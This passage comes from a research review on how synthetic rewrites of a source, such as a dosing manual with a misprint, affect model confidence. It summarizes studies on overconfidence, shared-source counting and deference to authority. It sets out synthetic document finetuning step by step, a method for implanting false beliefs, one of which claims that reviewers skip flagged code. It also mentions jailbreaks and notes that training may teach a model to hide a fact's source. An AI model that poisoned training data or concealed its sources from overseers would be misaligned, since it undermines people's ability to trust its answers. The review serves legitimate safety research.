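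Miao and Kearns then finetuned four larger models on up to 10,000 invented biographies. In the main experiment, 27.65% of the facts were monofacts, meaning they appeared only once in the training data. The researchers trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. When they asked the model about particular people, its error rate stayed about level, whereas the rate for a model trained without the repetition kept falling slowly.

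The benefit depended on the model and the timing. Late repetition also helped T5-Large, but it increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages made little difference to any of the models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reran the bigram experiment and found only a modest decrease in hallucination, which didn't grow steadily with the amount of repetition.

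Even the 40% reduction may not carry over to an assistant that answers questions. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote freely. They attribute the reduction to repetition making a model more likely to write about the facts it knows best, which leaves fewer chances to go wrong. When a nurse asks about a particular drug, the model can't switch to a subject it knows better. All the training facts in these experiments were also true. If one of the repeated examples had been false, the model would have produced that falsehood more often.

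The bound assumes that the training examples are independent draws from some distribution of facts, but 100 rewrites of one page are not 100 independent draws. A model that matches the expanded text is well calibrated to that text but miscalibrated to the distribution the manual came from, and the bound's miscalibration term captures this difference.

For most of the manual, this is a good trade. Suppose that without expansion the assistant can recall 40% of the 500 doses and guesses wrongly on the rest. It would be right about 39% of the time, since 2% of the printed doses are wrong. If expansion lets it recall every dose, it will be right 98% of the time. Even if it becomes certain of all 500, its average overconfidence will be only two percentage points. It would probably get an excellent score on a standard calibration test, although it would be certain of ten wrong doses.

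### Calibration as the synthetic share grows

Experiments on synthetic data rarely measure calibration directly. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured it in models trained partly on their own output. They finetuned Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0% to 50% synthetic text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a 30% synthetic share raised calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.08 to 0.14. The gap between average confidence and accuracy rose from 5 to 11 percentage points.

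Du and colleagues conclude that calibration worsens before accuracy does, which would make worsening calibration a useful early warning. But two of the paper's tables give different accuracies for the same condition. In one, accuracy falls from 24.1% to 19.3%, and in the other it falls only to 23.8%.

The gap is confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence must have started at about 29%. If accuracy fell to 23.8%, confidence rose to about 35%, a real increase. If accuracy fell to 19.3%, confidence was about 30%, and nearly all of the wider gap came from the model getting more answers wrong.

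The experiment is also a poor match for the dosing manual. Its synthetic text was the model's own unfiltered output, not an expansion of a trusted source, so the model introduced the errors itself. A better test would expand a source with known mistakes and compare the model's confidence in those entries with its confidence in the correct ones. Studies that deliberately implant false claims come closer to this.

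### Why repeated answers agree on the same mistake

A user who doubts an answer might ask the question again. This works well when the model is guessing, because conflicting answers are a clear sign that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Repeating a question to check an answer works badly when the model has learned an error, because each new answer comes from the same probabilities. If the assistant's first answer is 50 mg, three further answers will all match it about 89% of the time when the probability of that answer is 101/105, but less than 1% of the time when it is 20%. Agreement shows how concentrated the model's answers are, and expansion can concentrate them on a wrong dose as easily as on a right one.

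In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat their mistakes. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions, then collected three more answers to each. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further answers. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight and repeated two of them all three times.

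These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, and Meyer and colleagues didn't trace the errors to the models' training data. Even so, agreement was the weakest of the three confidence signals they tested. It ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 77% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 79% for Claude Sonnet 5, counting ties as half. The confidence that the models stated with their answers did so 96% and 94% of the time. Stated confidence would expose the misprint only if something in training had left the assistant unsure of the dose.

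Developers can train a model so that agreement among its answers is a better sign that they are correct. The method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples several answers to each question and rewards the model for being correct and for giving consistent answers mainly when they are correct. The method needs a reference answer to each question, and if the developer takes these from the faulty manual, it will reward the assistant for answering 50 mg every time.

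## Experiments that train models on many documents stating a falsehood

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Researchers usually pick a false claim, so they know which belief the documents should produce and can test for it. Most of this work is AI safety research, such as giving a model a known false belief to see whether auditors can find it. Developers can also use the technique to teach a model things they want it to know. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the specification that describes how the models should behave.

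### How the method works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the version that later studies build on. One of their false claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The steps are:

1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world where the claim is true.
2. Summarize it as a list of key facts.
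3. For each key fact, have a language model brainstorm types of document that might mention it, turn each type into more specific ideas, and write several documents for each idea.
4. Have a model critique and revise every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.
5. Finetune the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were extra pretraining text.

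Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. They tested for this with two kinds of multiple-choice question and with open-ended questions. In a stricter test, they gave the model full descriptions of the false world and the true one and asked which was more likely.

Claude 3.5 Haiku came to believe most of the 12 false claims, but scores on the strictest test fell as the claims became less plausible. After training on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when shown both descriptions side by side, it identified the inverse square law as correct.

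The new documents could also override correct knowledge from pretraining. Wang and colleagues taught models false information about four dangerous topics. When questioned with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, the models almost always gave the false version. An assistant that learned the 5 mg dose in pretraining could therefore still switch to 50 mg after training on tens of thousands of documents that say so.

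### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the method more thoroughly. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 documents for each fact mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens. The facts came from four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example of a false fact | What it conflicts with |
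|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's earlier training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

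The first tests measured generality, meaning whether the model used the false claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The finetuned models used the false claims in all three kinds of task, though less reliably when the claims were egregiously false.

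The researchers tested whether the belief held up when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, which lowered belief only slightly. In another, they asked it to find the error in a passage stating the false claim, and it typically failed unless the claim was among the least plausible. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. The finetuned models mostly held their position and often argued back with details from the invented background.

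A model that had only read the false claim in its prompt also used the claim in related tasks, but often abandoned it under this kind of pressure. The difference suggests that finetuning did more than teach the model to act as if the claim were true.

Slocum and colleagues also had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer and told it to look for contradictions. Across six facts, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect. Models switched answers mid-reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer, and for the more plausible facts they usually switched from the true answer to the false one. In one example, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

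Larger models were also no harder to mislead. Across model families from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief stayed level or rose with size, and GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, believed the false facts strongly. The results may not hold for current systems, because all of these models date from 2025 or earlier and 1,200 tokens of reasoning is short by the standards of late 2026.

The third group of tests used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether statements were true. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

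In a stricter test of whether any probe could distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on those and 20 other subjects, leaving one out each time for testing. The probes identified most of the false facts but missed all of those set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. A plausible error may therefore have no simple internal signal that separates it from the correct entries in the same manual.

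### Which features of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents stating a falsehood. The models usually came to believe it at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. For egregious falsehoods, belief kept increasing with more documents.

For the same number of training steps, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked about as well for plausible false claims but less well for egregious ones. For the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when the number of distinct documents fell from 40,000 to 2,000.

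The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that only paraphrased the universe context. This made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the fact, but models trained on more varied documents were much more likely to use it in related reasoning. For the dosing manual, paraphrases might be enough to make the assistant answer 50 mg when a nurse asks for the dose, but quizzes, case studies and worked calculations would make it more likely to use 50 mg when working out a month's supply.

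The researchers had Claude revise poor documents, some with placeholders such as "[Name Here]", with different goals. Making the documents agree more closely with the universe context, or state its content more directly, greatly increased the trained models' belief in the falsehood, while making them more realistic had a much smaller effect.

A mistake by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They first reported that the revision step drastically improved their results. In June 2025 they found that the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

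Synthetic expansion produces documents that are already largely consistent in this way, because they all come from the same page. When the page is wrong, a fidelity check keeps the documents consistent with its error, as the revision step does with the falsehood in these experiments.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the documents' apparent credibility mattered by rewriting the finished set in several versions. One attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed every affiliation and other mark of credibility. Belief in the claims was about the same with all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

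If this holds for expansion, removing the manual's name from the rewrites wouldn't make the assistant noticeably more cautious, and keeping it wouldn't make the error much more persuasive. The test is limited, though, because all of the documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a credible source and a doubtful one. The next section covers experiments in which models benefit from learning which sources to trust.

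The researchers also put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the model easily recognized the documents as untrustworthy when asked. The researchers succeeded when they trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the false facts were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer believed them.

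### Effects on other beliefs

A wrong dose could also affect what an assistant believes about related subjects. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to look for such effects in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The experiment used 40,000 to 80,000 documents for each of three egregious claims: the false baking tips, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

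The probes' estimate for the implanted claim rose in every case, but their estimates for related statements didn't always rise. For the baking claim, the estimate in the 3-billion-parameter model rose by 0.53, and the estimates for 20 related statements rose by 0.27 on average. In the larger model, the estimate for the claim rose by 0.38, while those for the related statements fell by 0.02. The change spread less to related statements in the larger model, except for the claim about mathematics, where the estimates for related statements rose by 0.16.

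Among related statements, probability estimates that started near 0 or 1 changed the most. Part of this is unavoidable, since a probability near 0 can hardly fall, but unrelated statements showed no such pattern. A model's strong initial confidence in a related fact may therefore do little to protect that belief from training on a falsehood.

Simple truths and falsehoods also became harder to separate in the experiment. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the probe's estimates for true and false statements was 0.88 before finetuning. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on the false claims, but stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations. The post's claim that false facts specifically caused the loss seems too strong, because training on mathematics problems also lowered the gap, to 0.75.

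In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a similar side effect with a different test. They measured how well models could tell real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river. Models finetuned on a single false fact lost this ability, even though each training set had only 10,000 documents.

### False facts supplied in a prompt

In that study, Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid training a new model for every false fact. They trained one model, based on Qwen3-8B, on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put a new false fact in the tag and tested whether the model would treat it as prior knowledge. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt.

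On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models finetuned on one fact each, except for facts set after the knowledge cutoff, but it was easier to argue out of a false belief than those models were. Additional reinforcement learning helped, but because it penalized any mention of the tag, it may have taught the model to hide the fact's source without strengthening the belief.

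Sutradhar and Roger also varied the number of documents for each fact. With 40 training facts, the belief rate was 0.21 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The tests used facts that were not in the training documents, so these rates measure how well the model learned to accept whatever was in the tag, not how many documents it takes to implant a particular false fact.

In one response they describe, which is more worrying for the dosing example, the model used a false fact in a coding task and a request for advice, invented authorities to support it, and dismissed the true account as outdated. An assistant that had learned the 50 mg dose could likewise give a nurse reasons for it that aren't in the manual, making one misprinted line look like a well-supported recommendation.

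### A bias that synthetic data did not strengthen

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected training on synthetic text to reinforce a known bias but found that it generally didn't.

They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often use a shortcut, predicting that the second sentence follows if all its words also appear in the first. The shortcut fails when "the doctor called the nurse" is followed by "the nurse called the doctor".

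Zhang and Pavlick finetuned Llama 2 7B on different amounts of human-written data to get six starting models. They had another copy of Llama 2 generate 1.8 million new examples, and trained each starting model on up to 73,080 of them. They expected scores to rise on an ordinary test and fall on a test designed to expose the shortcut, but this happened clearly for only one of the six models. On the shortcut test, human-written data usually helped more, or harmed less, than generated data, but by a smaller margin than they had expected.

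This may be because the generator mostly reproduced the bias already in the human-written data. In the paper's statistics, pairs with complete word overlap were more common in the synthetic data, but the link between overlap and the answer was barely stronger. The second sentence followed from the first in 92% of the overlapping pairs in the synthetic data, compared with 90% in the human-written data.

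The researchers then selected synthetic examples so that every pair labeled as following had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on pairs where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero.

This is some reassurance about errors that come from the rewriter's own habits, because a model's unfiltered output can contain enough counterexamples to keep a bias from growing. It is less reassuring about a misprint in the source, because if all 100 rewrites give 50 mg, the training data is closer to the deliberately biased set. The comparison is loose, since the study measured a reasoning shortcut in one fairly weak model, and Zhang and Pavlick say other biases may behave differently.

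### How well the comparison with expansion holds

The most obvious difference is the number of documents. In the main experiments, models usually came to believe the falsehood after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, 20 to 100 times the number of rewrites of the dosing page. Taken alone, that would suggest 100 rewrites are too few to produce belief.

Most of those documents contradicted something the model already knew, which not every error does. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false answer before training predicted later belief well, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) finetuned Llama on facts about companies, and accuracy began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact. That is far below the hundreds to thousands of restatements that Yang and colleagues estimated, probably because the method trains directly on isolated facts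 instead of on longer text that contains them. A hundred rewrites could therefore be plenty to teach a model an error about an obscure drug, but far too few for an error about aspirin.

Each document in these experiments also probably does more to establish the false claim than a document expanded from a manual would. The experimental documents are written to reinforce a universe context, which supplies background, reasons and consequences for the claim. Sutradhar and Roger also had a model edit out hedges and any allusion to the true fact. In an expanded manual, the wrong dose may be one number in a handout that is mainly about side effects.

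An ordinary misprint may be harder to detect than these implanted facts. The documents of Slocum and colleagues contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, presumably because the model that wrote them treated the claims as odd. Asking the trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact. A rewriter that doesn't detect the misprint has no reason to describe 50 mg as surprising, so the same question would be less likely to reveal the error.

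A model trained on tens of thousands of documents about one fact starts to bring it up in unrelated conversations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, reduced the bias in the model's internal representations towards the implanted fact. Only a small share of the expanded manual would concern its wrong doses, so the assistant would be unlikely to mention any of them unprompted, making the errors harder for its developers to notice.

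The main score in these experiments measures belief rather than confidence. It is the share of unambiguous answers that fit the false claim better than the true one. An assistant that said "50 mg, but check the label" would probably count as believing the claim, even though the caveat might prevent an overdose. The robustness tests are better evidence of confidence, because a belief that survives four rounds of argument is unlikely to be tentative. But they don't show whether a model's confidence exceeds the reliability of its source, because the claims had no real source.

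### The state of direct evidence

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that expands a trusted source that contains known errors and then measures a model's confidence in those errors. Several studies cover part of the question.

*It's All Training* uses the relevant kind of expansion. Its training examples also include markers of certainty, meant to teach a model to give a vaguer answer when it is unsure, such as the right century instead of a wrong date. The developers test whether models learn to use these markers in a calibrated way. But they treat the Wikipedia passages as verified, so they have no list of wrong entries to compare with the correct ones. If the markers reflect how well a model has learned a passage, a thoroughly learned error would be marked as highly certain.

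*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) comes closer to addressing confidence. It studies how a model's confidence relates to what it has learned by training it on facts from Wikipedia passages, chosen to match 1,935 questions about obscure subjects. It uses the facts as the passages state them. A similar design with some deliberately altered passages would directly test whether a model becomes confident in the errors it is trained on.

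Other studies look at an earlier step and count errors in the generated text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* did this for the web-style documents described above. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) checked 40 synthetic training answers and found a clear factual error in 11 of them, or 27.5% (95% confidence interval 16% to 43%). Most of the errors were specific details the generating model had made up, such as minimum scores and statistics attributed to real organizations. These counts don't measure how confident the trained model will be when it repeats the errors.

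Experiments with synthetic document finetuning use known falsehoods, which the expansion studies don't, and they show that consistent documents can create a false belief that resists argument. None has combined a real reference work, a realistic error rate and about 100 rewrites per entry. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Slocum and colleagues could generate 40,000 documents about a false fact for around $80.

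## Whether models notice that reports share a source

If a model could detect that 100 documents came from one page, it could treat them as a single report. Most tests of this ability put all the reports in one prompt, where the model can compare them. In training, documents arrive separately, so a model that passes these tests may still learn from repeated text as if each document were independent evidence.

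### When the prompt explains the dependence

The most exact test uses the binary model described earlier, in which two sources send three reports each. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 sets of these reports. The prompt included everything needed to calculate the right answer: the prior probability, the reliability of the reports, how strongly they depended on each other, and which ones shared a source.

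Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave a probability within 0.001 of the correct one for all but one or two of the sets. They also treated a reworded copy of a report almost exactly like a verbatim copy.

Two cheaper models made opposite mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. When three reports were perfect copies, it treated them like 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna tended to ignore the reports and most often answered with the prior probability.

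The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how this changed each model's error, measured as the average squared distance from the correct probability. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Dependence | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.044 | +0.030 | −0.014 |
| 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.007 | no clear change |
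| 0.6 | +0.012 | −0.010 | no clear change |
| 1 | 0 | −0.030 | no clear change |

Counting each source once is only correct when the reports are perfect copies. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, so they replaced nearly perfect answers with the rule's errors. A squared error of 0.044 corresponds to being wrong by about 21 percentage points. Haiku also followed it closely, which helped when its own overcounting was worse than the rule's undercounting. Luna mostly didn't follow it. With zero dependence, Luna's answer matched the rule's in only one of the 415 sets where the rule gave something other than the prior. The instruction still moved Luna's answers in the right direction on average.

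Faithful rewrites of the dosing page are perfect copies as far as the dose is concerned, so the instruction would be correct for them. It would help a model like Haiku and would not harm one like Opus.

Real readers rarely know exactly how dependent reports are on each other. In a follow-up on 998 sets, the prompt described the dependence only in words. Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 and 435 sets, respectively, compared with all 998 when the prompt gave the numbers. This is a harsh standard, since the models could no longer calculate the exact answer from the prompt. At a dependence of 0.3, Opus treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones, fairly close to the correct figure of 1.70.

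### Recognizing a cue without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which sources disagree about something, such as a schedule or a location. In separate requests, they asked which source had been more reliable in the past and which claim the model supported. They then swapped the two sources' records to see whether the model supported the other claim.

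They also varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. These are results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose a particular claim:

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the sources' records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
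| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but they differed widely in how much this affected their choices. GPT-6 Sol always switched sides when the records were reversed, and Qwen3.8-27B never did. Some models also responded to details that aren't evidence. For example, changing the order of the reports shifted the choices of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 44 points.

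The independence figures measure how much a model's choices respond to independence. These scenarios have no correct answer, so GPT-5.4's 70.2 could be too high, too low or about right. GPT-6 Sol may be able to recognize a shared source despite its score of 0.7. It followed the sources' records completely in the swap test, and if it did the same here, independence could not have changed its choice. A forced choice also hides changes in confidence, because a model that drops from 95% to 70% confidence still picks the same claim. The closely related GPT-6.1 Sol handled shared sources almost perfectly in the test by Shao and colleagues, which asked for probabilities.

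Instructions can change how a model uses a cue. Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a structured record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. The principle raised the effect of source reliability by 39 and 47 percentage points. In a 9-billion-parameter model, it instead changed how the model responded to shared evidence.

The same gap between recognition and use appears in medicine, where one clinical trial often produces several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a claim about a treatment, supporting passages from a trial, and two further papers. For example, the claim that erenumab reduces migraines came with the main report of the STRIVE trial. The two further papers were a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

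When asked which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right in all ten attempts for each of three treatments. In separate requests, it was given only the paper from the same trial as additional evidence and asked to assess the combined evidence. It marked that paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each treatment. It recognized exact repeats, so the mistake was specific to papers that looked different.

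Krishna and colleagues then told the model to combine evidence by trial. For two further treatments, the mistake fell from four attempts in five to none, and GPT-5.5 still gave credit to independent trials. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the mistake every time. The study covers few treatments, and repeated attempts at one question are not separate cases. The recognition question also drew the model's attention to the issue, which the assessment did not. A model reading a quiz, a handout and a nurse's summary that all came from one manual probably gets no such prompt either.

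Kawada and Kellis (2026) report a more general version of the gap in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. In tests with logical constraints, some models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers proposed to them, even though they correctly rejected those answers when asked only to check them. But across the study's 12 models, successive pieces of evidence had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, so we shouldn't assume that models simply add up everything they read.

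### Copies, rewordings and notes about their origin

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested situations closer to synthetic expansion. They showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by news reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

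| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

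The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the percentages measure how persuasive the reports were, not how well the models detect lies.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 were far more likely to accept a claim when given two extra copies of it. Part of the effect came from the number of outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Identical text had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Synthetic data expansion produces varied wording, so a model that discounts verbatim copies could still be swayed by rewrites.

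The notes helped only some of the models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted. It accepted 64% of claims after one report, so it should have accepted about 64% again if it had counted three copies as one report. Instead it accepted none, and it also rejected the true claims. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treats the note as a warning and doesn't count sources. All four models are from 2024 or 2025. The results of Shao and colleagues suggest that the best current models would do better, at least with a clear explanation of how the reports depend on each other.

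*Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) also compared models with an exact Bayesian answer, using verbatim copies and model-written summaries. According to Shao and colleagues, it found that statements about sources can weaken the effect of truly distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is at most about three percentage points when starting from even odds. This side effect is much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but in the same direction.

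Repetition can also outweigh a model's preference for better sources. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the attributions changed the probability the models gave each answer. They presented each of the 7,440 conflicting pairs in both orders, because many models favor whichever option comes first.

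The models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. The researchers also developed a finetuning method that reduced this bias towards repeated information by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. Training therefore seems able to correct some of the overcounting. If an assistant searched for the dose and found one correct page from a drug regulator among many handouts derived from the faulty manual, this bias could lead it to give the manual's wrong dose.

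### The pull of an authoritative label

An expanded document may name the respected manual it came from. Two studies measured how strongly such labels pull models towards wrong answers. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, with and without a sentence attributing a wrong answer to someone. They counted how often models switched from a correct answer to the suggested one.

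In this experiment, models switched 41.1% of the time overall when the sentence attributed the answer to "a subject expert", and 12.5% when it attributed the same answer to most people who had seen the question. With the expert attribution, the rate was 66% for Gemma-4-31B, 37% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, and 17% for GPT-5.4.

Another version gave the source a record of being right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Raising the source's accuracy from 20% to 90% increased Gemma's switching rate from 1.3% to 58.6% and Claude's from 2.6% to 20.3%. It made little difference to GPT-5.4, which rarely switched, or to Qwen, which switched about a quarter of the time at every level.

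The models had to answer with a single letter and, where possible, without extended reasoning, so they may be harder to sway in ordinary use. Ravikiran and Vohra also didn't measure how often models switch to the same wrong answer after an irrelevant sentence, which makes the smallest rates hard to interpret. The missing baseline matters less for the large difference between the expert and the majority.

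Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in four newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The models followed wrong answers from apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user's wrong beliefs. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

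Deference is often reasonable because a model can't know in advance that the expert is wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which half of the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Opus 5 adopted 27% of suggestions from credible sources and 21% of those from users, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 98% and 78%, respectively. Opus was harder to mislead than Sonnet, but also harder to correct. Prompts that made models defer less to users also made them less likely to accept well-supported corrections.

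A reader should give the dosing manual's reputation full weight, but count it only once, however many handouts cite it. Naming the manual in every handout in a prompt makes each one more persuasive, but it also gives the model the information to tell that they share a source. The studies of recognition and use suggest that many models will give each handout more weight and overlook the shared source unless someone points it out.

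### Why skill at reading may not help in training

A quiz about the drug and a lecture handout may appear thousands of steps apart in training, and the learning algorithm never compares them. It reduces the loss on each one, regardless of how the model might answer if asked about their sources.

Repetition does have a diminishing effect, but for the wrong reason. A model calculates a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives the correct next token a probability p, then the training signal pushing that token's score up is proportional to

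1 − p.

At a probability of 20% the push is 0.8, and at 96% it is 0.04. The hundredth rewrite of the dosing page therefore changes the model much less than the first. But a separate clinical study that confirmed the dose in the same words would have just as little effect, because the push depends on how predictable the text is, not on whether its evidence is independent.

Recognizing a document as untrustworthy doesn't necessarily reduce its effect in training either, as the synthetic document experiments with warnings showed. Models have a similar gap between recognition and use in prompts, but an instruction to count each source once can't fix the gap in training as easily. By the time a user gives that instruction, the assistant no longer has the documents, only their effect on its parameters.

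A study of coin tosses suggests that models rely on having the evidence in front of them. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told nine open-weight models about a coin, either by listing 64 tosses or by giving only the number of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. An ideal observer would give the earlier evidence the weight of 64 tosses in both cases. The models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when it was listed and 9 to 151 when it was summarized. When they first wrote out the counts while reasoning, they gave it a nearly correct weight of 58 to 67 tosses.

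The researchers conclude that these models store an answer without the evidence for it, and reread the text to determine how confident to be. If that is right, an assistant that learned the dose in training has no text to reread. The support for this is indirect, because the researchers did no training and instead created beliefs without text by altering the models' internal activity. Beliefs created that way were fragile in the two smallest models, while beliefs from synthetic document finetuning survived several rounds of argument. A trained belief can evidently be firm, but its firmness need not match the amount of evidence for it.

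Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each lie appeared in one original report and ten verbatim copies, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, as the reports arrived. When it trained on every report, it absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people. When it trained only on the first report of each claim, it absorbed 83%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This result doesn't show that repetition is harmless. The training procedure regularly replayed claims the model had already accepted, so even a claim accepted once could come up many times. The claims were also single short sentences, which are easier to learn than a dose buried in a handout. The researchers counted a lie as absorbed if it became the model's top answer, so the result doesn't show whether the copies made the model more confident.

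### Learning which sources to trust

Training can teach a model to learn more from some documents than from others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of well-known people with meaningless aliases and finetuned a model in two stages.

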